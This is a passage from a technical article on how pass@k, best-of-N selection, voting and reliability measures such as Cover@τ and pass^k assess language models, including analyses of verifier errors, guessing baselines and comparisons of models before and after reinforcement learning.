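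The best-known result from the same work, on SWE-bench Lite, doesn't use a selector. The benchmark consists of real bug reports and feature requests from software projects, and a model solves one by editing the project's code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. A task counted as solved if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests, so the 56% is pass@250. A developer with an open bug report usually doesn't have those tests, because they typically come with the human fix.

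The cost comparison in this work has the same limitation. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.62% of the issues. One attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.70%. The cheaper model's advantage depends on identifying the right attempt out of five at no extra cost.

Even the benchmark tests were sometimes unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code, though removing these problems gave similar results. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with Python reference solutions had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests.

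### How far better selectors have closed the gap

Later work has closed much of the gap on some tasks. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) present Weaver, a selector that combines 33 reward models and judges. They drew 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on four benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Average accuracy was 68.4% for the first response, 72.2% for a majority vote and 87.7% for Weaver. Pass@100 was 91.9%, so the selection gap was 19.7 points with voting and 4.2 with Weaver.

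Weaver's advantage comes from weighting its verifiers, the models that assess each response. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models gave 69.1%, barely better than taking the first response. The weights matter because verifiers differ in how well they distinguish correct responses from wrong ones. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 4.5. If another accepts 60% of correct responses and 50% of wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

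Weaver estimates these acceptance rates mostly without using known correct answers. It uses how often each pair of verifiers agrees, since two accurate verifiers agree more often than two that guess. The calculation assumes that verifiers make their mistakes independently. It also requires the overall share of correct responses, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated from a labelled 1% of the test questions.

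Real verifiers share many mistakes. Iyengar examined eight language-model judges from the Weaver data on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at this rate, about 15% of wrong answers would have been accepted by six or more judges. The actual share was a third. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed the accuracy of the selected answers by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 samples per question.

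A selector that works well on one benchmark can do poorly on another. When Iyengar picked the response with the highest Weaver score, accuracy on MATH-500 was 86% to 93%, depending on N. On 646 GPQA questions it was about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, but that is a smaller subset, and a newer Llama model generated the answers. These differences make the two results hard to compare, and it remains unclear how well the method transfers.

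One way to compare selectors is by the share of the possible gain they achieve. The gain achieved is best-of-N accuracy minus the accuracy of one attempt, and the possible gain is pass@N minus the accuracy of one attempt. A random pick gets 0% and a perfect selector gets 100%.

| Source and task | One attempt | Selected answer | Pass@N | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, MATH, N = 10,000 | 27% | 41.4% | 98.4% | 20% |
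| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four benchmarks, N = 100 | 68.4% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| *LoHoSearch* (2026), long web searches, N = 16 | 9.3% | 24.6% | 38.3% | 53% |
| *GRACE*, questions about data tables | 62.9% | 66.9% | 77.6% | 27% |

The *LoHoSearch* figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with a selector that picks the answer the model expresses the most confidence in. This selector beat both ordinary and weighted voting. The rows differ in task, model and N, so they can't be used to rank the selectors, but they show that the gap was still large on some tasks in 2026.

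The accuracy of best-of-N depends heavily on how easily the selector can recognise a correct answer when most samples are wrong. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on problems where 32 samples included both correct and wrong answers. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using arithmetic, the verifier had an error rate of 3.1%, compared with 24.7% for voting. When correct samples were in the minority, it picked a correct one 92.9% of the time on Countdown but only 38.3% of the time on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. A likely reason is that checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic, while checking a word problem also requires interpreting the text.

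### The limit of voting

As N grows, a majority vote settles on the model's most probable final answer. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inference Scaling Laws* that voting accuracy converges to the share of problems where that answer is correct. Expected accuracy approaches this limit exponentially fast, which explains why voting curves flatten early.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer on 30% of attempts, one particular wrong answer on 40%, and various other wrong answers on the rest. Pass@10 is 97%, but a vote among many samples almost always picks the common wrong answer, so voting does worse than a single attempt. If the 30% and 40% were swapped, voting would approach 100%. On a whole benchmark, voting improves accuracy over a single attempt if its gains on problems where the correct answer is the most common exceed its losses on the others.

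A reward-weighted vote converges in the same way, but to the answer with the highest product of probability and average score. In the example, if the correct answer had an average score of 0.8 and the common wrong one 0.5, the correct answer would win, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is greater than 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Wu and colleagues argue informally that weighting raises the limit whenever the reward model is better than random. In their experiments, the weighted vote consistently did better than the plain one.

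Weighted voting can fail even when the scores are perfectly accurate, if wrong answers earn partial credit. Suppose the correct answer has a score of 1 and appears on 10% of attempts, while a partly correct one has a score of 0.5 and appears on 30%. The partly correct answer wins the weighted vote by 0.15 to 0.10, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. Picking the highest-scoring answer would give the correct one. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove that such cases exist for any weighting that increases with the score, provided the correct answer is rare enough.

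### High-scoring errors

Best-of-N with a reward model can get worse as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer with a very high score. Suppose 50% of attempts are correct and score 0.8, 49% are wrong and score 0.3, and 1% are wrong but score 0.95. The selector picks a correct answer if the N attempts include at least one correct answer and no high-scoring error, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.49^N.

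| N | Best-of-N | Pass@N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 92.8% | 98.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | practically 100% |
| 300 | 4.9% | practically 100% |

The reward model in this example separates correct answers from wrong ones 98% of the time, which is enough for N = 6 but not for N = 300. A reward model with a low average error can still badly misscore rare answers, because they hardly affect the average. With a root-mean-square error of 0.05 over the model's attempts, the score can be off by 0.5 for an answer that appears once in 100 attempts, and by 1, the whole range of the scale, for an answer that appears once in 400.

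Di and colleagues generalize this. They measure regret, the difference in quality between the best possible answer and the best answer submitted, on a scale from 0 to 1. Once N is large enough that the correct answer is likely to appear, the worst-case regret of best-of-N grows at least in proportion to the reward model's error times the square root of N, until it reaches a constant.

A method is called scaling-monotonic if a sufficiently accurate reward model keeps its regret low however large N gets. Formally, for a fixed prompt, number of submitted answers and probability of the correct answer, every δ > 0 must have an error level ε₀ and a number N₀ such that regret is at most δ for all N ≥ N₀ and all reward models with error up to ε₀. Best-of-N isn't scaling-monotonic because, if the reward model has any error, a large enough N can lead it to select a wrong answer that the reward model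 overrates. Majority voting isn't either, because a more accurate reward model doesn't change which answer is most common.

Best-of-Majority, proposed by Di and colleagues, combines the two selectors. It discards answers that appear less often than a minimum frequency and picks the remaining answer with the highest reward. In the example above, a minimum frequency of 5% would almost always remove the high-scoring errors at N = 300 and keep the correct answer. Di and colleagues prove that the method is scaling-monotonic and that, up to constant factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee.

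In tests with Qwen3-4B on problems from the 2024 AIME, with N ranging from 100 to 2,000, best-of-N tended to get worse as N grew, and majority voting scored low throughout. Best-of-Majority beat both from N = 200 upwards and did not decline much.

Best-of-Majority protects against the harm from large N, but its frequency threshold means it misses most very rare correct answers. With the 0.5% threshold used in most of these tests, an answer must appear at least 10 times in 2,000 samples. The method therefore discards a correct answer that appears only twice, even though that answer counts towards pass@2,000. The guarantee also requires a threshold matched to the probability of the correct answer, which a user does not know in advance.

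### The cap from wrong answers that pass

A different limit applies when the selector accepts or rejects each attempt separately, as unit tests do. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show that a selector that accepts some wrong answers caps accuracy at any N. Let p be the success probability, τ the chance that the selector accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

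- The selector accepts a correct answer, with probability τp.
- The selector accepts a wrong answer, with probability f(1 − p).
- The selector rejects the attempt, and the model tries again.

More attempts make it more likely that the selector accepts something, but they don't change the share of accepted answers that are correct. The cap on accuracy is therefore

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Iyengar gives the exact accuracy for N attempts at one problem as the cap multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the selector accepts an attempt. The formula assumes a random choice among accepted attempts and counts the problem as a failure if the selector accepts none.

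For Llama 3.1 8B on the HumanEval programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues treat 58% of the problems as easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. The cap for easy problems is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.25 × 0.13), or 96.4%. For hard problems it is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.25 × 0.87), or 37.4%. The weighted average is 71.6%.

| N | Accuracy of the selected program | Pass@N with a perfect grader |
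|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| 10 | 71.4% | 89.6% |
| 100 | 71.6% | practically 100% |

Ten attempts already bring the accuracy within 0.2 points of the cap. To raise the cap, a developer needs either a model with a higher p or tests that reject more wrong programs.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on real models by selecting programs with the original HumanEval tests and grading them with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded decimals down, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For several weaker models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could bring these models up to GPT-4o's level with those tests.

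A strong model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests than a weak model's. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 1.5% of those from Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. The stronger model can still have the higher cap because it writes fewer wrong programs. The cap is 95.6% on a problem with p = 0.87 and f = 0.31, and 88.1% on one with p = 0.10 and f = 0.015.

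The best number of attempts is even smaller if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer. In the example, a program accepted on a hard problem is wrong 62.6% of the time, so trying hard problems does more harm than good on average if the harm from a wrong program is more than 0.6 times the benefit of a correct one. The model solves most easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free.

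A selector that picks the highest-scoring answer has a similar limit. Iyengar proves that its accuracy converges to the share of correct answers at the very top of the score distribution. In the example with high-scoring errors, every answer with the top score of 0.95 is wrong, so the limit is zero.

### What a best-of-N score measures

A best-of-N score measures the model that generates the answers and the selector together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared two sizes of Llama model on the same four benchmarks. With majority voting, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 57.2% and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 71.6%. When Weaver selected the answers instead, using verifiers of at most 8 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 70.0%, almost closing the gap.

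The choice of selector can also change which generator appears best. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found such reversals when comparing ways of generating workflow plans. Best-of-N comparisons should therefore use the same selector for every generator, and the result may not hold for another selector.

The selector's computation counts toward the system's total compute. Running all of Weaver's verifiers on 100 responses takes about 35 exaFLOPs, or 3.5 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single model with 400 million parameters to imitate the verifiers' combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced the verification computation by up to 99.97%.

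Some selectors lower the solve rate when N is small. Iyengar examined a coding agent that solved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software issues, with a single attempt at each. Discarding attempts that a language-model judge rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to fall back on.

Pass@N measures the success rate a user can get in practice when the user has a grader as good as the one used to compute the score, as with proof checkers such as Lean. If the checker runs out of time on a valid proof, the user can generate more proofs. The formal statement must still match the problem the user wants to solve.

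For code, a user can achieve the pass@N score in practice if adequate tests exist before the model starts work and the user can run them on every attempt. The public CodeContests tests are close to adequate, since Iyengar found that they rarely accept wrong programs. The original HumanEval tests are too weak, and the SWE-bench tests usually don't exist yet when a developer needs the fix. For small N, a person can also select the answer. If a programmer reads three suggested fixes and can reliably recognise a correct one, pass@3 measures how often the tool helps.

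## When more attempts inflate the score

Pass@k can rise with k even when a model isn't reasoning its way to the answer. Graders for mathematics and multiple-choice tests usually check only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a flawed derivation counts as a success if it ends in the right answer. Pass@k requires only one such success in k attempts.

### Guessing baselines

A model that picks at random among M equally likely answers has p = 1/M, so its pass@k is

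1 − (1 − 1/M)^k

Random guessing on four-option questions gives a pass@k of 25% with one attempt and 90% with eight. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single random guess is right 0.1% of the time, but 1,024 guesses per problem give a pass@k of about 64%.

| Answer format | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 50% | 99.6% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
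| Four options | 25% | 90.0% | 99.99% | practically 100% |
| 30 possible values | 3.3% | 23.8% | 66.2% | practically 100% |
| Whole number from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 64.1% |

The third row matches a case in *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025), which tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on computer-generated probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values across the test set. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100%.

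A model may favour common answers, which the simplest baseline, uniform guessing, ignores. An evaluator can correct for this by measuring how often the model's answers to the other problems match this problem's reference answer. That rate estimates q, the chance that one attempt is right without the model having read the problem. The baseline for the problem is then g = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

To remove the effect of guessing, suppose that each attempt succeeds by reasoning with probability r and otherwise makes a guess that is right with probability q. The attempt fails only if both fail, so 1 − p = (1 − r)(1 − q). Raising both sides to the power k and rearranging gives the pass@k due to reasoning alone:

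(pass@k − g) / (1 − g)

The division is needed because some lucky guesses fall on problems that the model also solves by reasoning. If a model has a pass@8 of 95% on four-option questions, subtraction alone leaves 5 points, while the corrected score is 50%. An AIME pass@1,024 of 80% is corrected to 44%. The formula works for a benchmark average if q is the same for every problem; otherwise, the evaluator should correct each problem's score before averaging.

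The correction also magnifies noise. With a baseline of 90%, each point of error in the raw score becomes ten points in the corrected one. The correction also assumes that failed attempts are fresh guesses, but models often repeat the same wrong answer. A model's raw score can then fall below the baseline, which makes the corrected score negative. The baseline is therefore more useful for identifying scores that carry little information than for measuring how much of a score is luck.

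### Right answers from flawed reasoning

A false positive is a solution with a correct final answer but a flawed derivation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step. They used three general-purpose Llama models and three Qwen models specialised in mathematics, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took 90 problems from the AIME, 100 from MATH and 100 from Omni-MATH, a harder, Olympiad-level set.

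The models attempted each problem up to 256 times, and a reward model helped select one solution by best-of-N or a weighted vote. Other runs used tree search, which builds a solution one step at a time. The human graders looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, but could ignore slips that did not affect the answer. The false-positive rate was the share of automatically accepted solutions that had a substantive flaw.

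In one example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to compute a ratio of two sums over pairs of subsets. Its response describes how one could count the pairs, derive a formula and simplify it, but does none of these steps before giving the correct answer, 245. The number may be a guess or may come from the training data, and an automatic grader accepts it either way.

Both automatic and hand-checked accuracy generally rose with N, but the gap between them persisted, so extra attempts did not get rid of false positives. Qwen2.5-Math-72B had higher false-positive rates on harder benchmarks. On the AIME, the general-purpose models had higher rates than the mathematics models. Even the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model had a lower rate than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

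Wang and colleagues also found a much higher false-positive rate for pass@N than for best-of-N. Pass@N scored far above best-of-N under automatic grading, but checking the solutions by hand narrowed the gap. Part of the selection gap on hard problems therefore comes from solutions that a good selector should not pick.

Pass@k is more exposed to false positives because it counts a problem as solved if even one attempt gets the right answer. Suppose that on half the problems in a set, a model reaches the right answer through valid reasoning in 80% of attempts. On the other half, it never reasons correctly but reaches the right answer by mistake in 1% of attempts. These false positives make up only about 1% of its correct attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, its pass@k is 81.7%, but 39% of the problems counted as solved have only false positives.

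*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Google's Minerva models, reports an earlier hand check of the most doubtful correct samples, those from problems that a majority vote got wrong and only one sample got right. Of these samples, 60% had correct reasoning, though some skipped explanations, and 16% had the right approach with a minor mistake. The other 24% were false positives, including 8% on problems that required reading a graph. Applying a false-positive rate of 30%, the paper lowered the share of correct results from 41%, as graded automatically, to an estimated 29%. Of all the correctly solved problems, 90% had more than one correct sample.

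These studies used models that wrote short solutions. More recent evidence on long reasoning suggests that many errors in correct solutions are harmless. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) had a jury of language models look for defects in Nemotron-3-Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME problems. Solutions with a correct final answer averaged 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that the jury considered fatal to the argument. Solutions with a wrong answer averaged 4.86, including 2.31 fatal ones.

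*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had a correct answer but contained a reasoning error. Only two lacked a valid argument for the answer, so a false-positive rate depends heavily on whether graders count errors that the model later corrects. One of those two solutions was for a question that asked, in part, whether a quantity in a violin model went up or down, and a guess at that part would be right half the time.

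Formal proofs avoid the problem because a proof checker verifies every step. For ordinary text, evaluators can grade the reasoning as well as the answer, as the CoT-Pass@K variant does. This requires a grader that can find errors in the reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two open models were poor at finding such errors on a test set of 453 solutions.

### Pass@k as an average over reliability thresholds

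Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k is a misleading measure of what a model can solve, because it sets no minimum reliability. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. A model with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.05 and 0 on four problems has a Cover@0.2 of 50% and a Cover@0.8 of 25%.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. To see why, give each attempt a random number between 0 and 1, and let the attempt succeed if its number is at most p. At least one of k attempts succeeds exactly when the smallest of the k numbers is at most p. The smallest number acts as a random threshold τ, and its density is

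k(1 − τ)^(k − 1)

This is the Beta(1, k) distribution. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ

For k = 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve, which is the average accuracy. As k grows, the weight shifts to thresholds near zero. With k = 8, 95% of the weight is on thresholds below 0.31, and with k = 1,024, 95% is on thresholds below 0.003.

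As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems where p, the chance that a single attempt is correct, is above zero. A model sampled without a top-p cut-off gives every token some probability, so p is above zero on practically any problem with a short final answer. With enough attempts, almost any model, even a weak one, would therefore approach 100% on such problems.

Pass@k and a reliability threshold can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose model C guesses among 50 equally likely answers on every problem, so p = 0.02. Model D has p = 0.9 on 70% of the problems and p = 0 on the rest.

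| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 2% | 63% |
| Pass@8 | 14.9% | 70.0% |
| Pass@100 | 86.7% | 70% |
| Pass@1,000 | practically 100% | 70% |
| Cover@0.2 | 0% | 70% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 70% |

The guesser overtakes model D at k = 60. Dragoi and colleagues prove that a model with higher Cover@τ than another at every threshold also has higher pass@k at every k. The converse is false. For example, a model with p = 0.5 on every problem has higher pass@k at every k above 1 than a model with p = 1 on half of the problems and p = 0 on the rest, but the first model has lower Cover@τ at every threshold above 0.5.

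The ranking of real models can change too. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on algebra problems with several reinforcement-learning algorithms and tested the resulting models on integrals. The version trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, had a Cover@0.2 of 66.0%, compared with 62.0% for the version trained with KL-Cov, an algorithm designed to keep the model's answers varied. At a threshold of 0.8, the KL-Cov version led by 56.3% to 48.7%.

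Cover@τ reduces the influence of rare successes, but it does not show whether they came from luck or reasoning. A model that finds a valid solution once in a thousand attempts has the same p as one that guesses an AIME answer at random. The threshold must also exceed the guessing rate to exclude guessers. On four-option questions, a blind guesser has p = 0.25 and therefore a Cover@0.2 of 100%. A flawed method that reliably gives the right answer passes any threshold.

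Cover@τ is also harder to estimate than pass@k. The evaluator has to compare the observed success rate c/n with the threshold, and the result is noisy for problems whose true success rate p is near τ. With eight samples and τ = 0.8, a problem with p = 0.75 should not count, but 37% of the time it gets at least seven correct answers and is counted. No estimator based on a fixed number of samples can be unbiased for every p, because its expected value is a polynomial in p, while a problem's contribution to Cover@τ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

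### Measures of consistency

The all-correct rate, pass^k, gives most weight to high thresholds. All k attempts succeed exactly when the largest of the k random numbers is at most p, so pass^k is an average of Cover@τ weighted by the density kτ^(k − 1), which concentrates near τ = 1 as k grows. Adding attempts can never raise pass^k or lower pass@k.

Between these extremes lies G-Pass@k, the measure by Liu and colleagues that requires at least a fraction τ of the k attempts to be correct. If m is the smallest whole number that is at least τk, the formula for one problem is the sum, over every j from m to k, of

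C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

If c of n samples are correct, the unbiased estimate is the fraction of all k-sample subsets that contain at least m correct samples. The scores for k = 4 in the earlier example, where four problems had 8, 4, 1 and 0 correct answers out of eight, are as follows.

| Correct attempts required out of 4 | G-Pass@4 |
|---|---|
| 1 (pass@4) | 62.1% |
| 2 | 43.9% |
| 3 | 31.1% |
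| 4 (all-correct rate) | 25.4% |

As k grows with τ fixed, the observed success rate in each group gets closer to p, so G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ, except for problems exactly at the threshold. G-Pass@k suits an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate from a modest number of samples. Cover@τ does not depend on k, but it requires enough samples to estimate each p well. Liu and colleagues focus on thresholds of 0.5 and above to measure stability, while Dragoi and colleagues use a low and a high threshold to compare breadth with reliability.

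### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published a benchmark based on the all-correct rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy questions, some with images, in 136 families of four, each made up of an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

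*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes the exam's main score, family pass^4, as the share of families in which a model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts. This requires 16 correct answers per family, so a model with a 99% chance of being right on every question would score only 85%.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt and scored 100% on family pass@4, which requires only one success among the repeated attempts. On family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the difference between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

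OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest. It answered 97.8% of single attempts correctly, according to Faisal, and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If every question had carried an independent 2.2% chance of error, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families, so its errors were concentrated in a small number of them. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

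Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Because they deliberately selected questions that models can fail, these scores do not measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. The questions also had to be easy for people, and at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' single-attempt accuracy.

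Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text and symbols. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that images appear in 316 of the 544 questions (58%). A model used only for text might therefore look more reliable than its overall score suggests.

### When a rare success matters

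One success in a thousand attempts is still valuable if a proof checker can find it. Random guessing is very unlikely to produce a long valid proof, and the checker rejects flawed derivations, so luck adds little to pass@1,000 on formal proofs. This defence does not apply to tests that check only a final number, because a user without the answer key has to rely on an imperfect selector to choose among the samples.

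Rare successes matter in safety testing because a single one can do harm. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can try 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Cover@0.2 for the attack would be 0%, which would wrongly suggest that the model was safe. A better test sets k to the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. The grader still has to check that the answer would help the attacker, since counting useless answers would inflate the measured risk.

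### Keeping k moderate

Where no such checker exists, the evidence on guessing and false positives favours a moderate k. Dragoi and colleagues warn that chance dominates at large k when there are few possible answers, and Wang and colleagues found that pass@N accepts more flawed solutions than best-of-N. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* stops at k = 32, which it describes as large enough to capture how well a model explores different solutions.

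How large k can reasonably be depends on the answer format. To keep the guessing baseline below 5%, k should be less than about 0.05 divided by the chance that one guess is right. AIME answers allow up to 51 attempts. For four-option questions, even one attempt is too many, so the evaluator should use average accuracy or remove the options and ask for a written answer.

At k = 32, the score from blind guessing therefore depends heavily on the benchmark. Blind guessing scores 3.2% on the AIME, but would score 99.99% on GPQA Diamond in its usual four-option format. The models in the *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* experiments scored between 50.5% and 84.9% on GPQA Diamond, before and after training. If they saw the four options, they probably scored below blind guessing because they often repeated the same wrong choice or gave no usable answer. In that case, a training method could raise pass@32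 by making a model's answers more varied, without improving its knowledge of science.

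## Using pass@k to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning

Researchers use pass@k at large k to test whether reinforcement learning has given a model new abilities or only made it more consistent. In many comparisons, the model is more accurate on a single attempt after reinforcement learning, but the original model solves more problems when both get hundreds of attempts. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this about the models' reasoning.

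### How the training works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little or no further training. The model writes several attempts at each training problem. An automatic check gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes rewarded attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

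GRPO, the algorithm in most of the studies below, compares each attempt with the rest of its group. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

(r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to that update.

The expected reward of one attempt is the success probability p, so the objective of RLVR is to raise average accuracy on the training problems. This objective gives no extra weight to solving new problems, because raising p by ten percentage points counts the same on a problem the model has never solved as on one it already solves half the time.

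### Base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR on three kinds of task.

| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
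| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

Most of the trained mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO directly to base models. All models sampled at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and most could write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. The prompts contained no worked examples. Yue and colleagues set the number of samples n equal to the largest k on each curve, typically 128 to 1,024. The right-hand end of each curve is noisy because this is the minimum n needed to estimate pass@k at that k.

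The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems that includes many from physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME results, scored nearly 30 points higher than their base models on AIME 2024 at k = 1, but the base models overtook them too as k increased. Results on the programming and image tasks were similar.

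The trained models mostly solved a subset of the problems that the base models solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

The pattern has exceptions in the same work. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms on 2,000 Omni-MATH problems. On 821 other Omni-MATH problems, the base model had a pass@256 of 69.1%. The trained models ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of them scored higher than the base model. On MATH500, all six beat the base model at k = 256, by one to six problems out of 500.

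Yue and colleagues chose pass@k over best-of-N and majority voting because those methods can fail to select a correct solution the model has produced. They state that they used pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness.

They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k tested. They concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR mostly makes existing ones more likely.

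### Checking the reasoning by hand

A base model could lead at large k through lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the problems where luck matters most, those that a model solved at least once but on fewer than 5% of attempts. For each problem, they checked whether at least one correct answer came with correct reasoning.

| Benchmark | Base or starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
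| GSM8K | 24 of 25 problems | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024, filtered | 5 of 6, plus one unclear case | 4 of 6 |
| Mathematics with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The AIME check excluded problems that were easy to guess. Qwen2.5-7B was prompted to answer without any reasoning, and the problems it occasionally got right were dropped, which left 18 of the 30. The base model still overtook the trained one on those 18.

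These checks show that base models can sometimes solve hard problems with valid reasoning. But they cover few problems, and the AIME counts differ by only one between the two models, so they can't show how much of the base models' lead would remain if only solutions with valid reasoning counted.

### A worked crossover

Suppose model A solves half the problems with p = 0.9 and never solves the rest, while model B has p = 0.2 on every problem. Model A's pass@k is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^k), and model B's is 1 − 0.8^k.

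| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 49.5% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 49.95% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 16 | 50.0% | 97.2% |

Model A has the higher pass@k up to k = 3, and model B has the higher pass@k from k = 4. If A were a trained version of B, training would have made half the problems much easier and the other half impossible. Average accuracy would have more than doubled, and a report of pass@1 alone would show only the improvement.

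### From higher pass@k to greater capacity

In this example, model B solves more problems within 16 attempts. Calling this "greater reasoning capacity" requires further assumptions, because correct answers can come from guessing and capacity could also mean reliability. On Cover@τ with a threshold of 0.5, which measures the share of problems a model answers correctly in at least half of its attempts, model A scores 50% and model B scores 0%.

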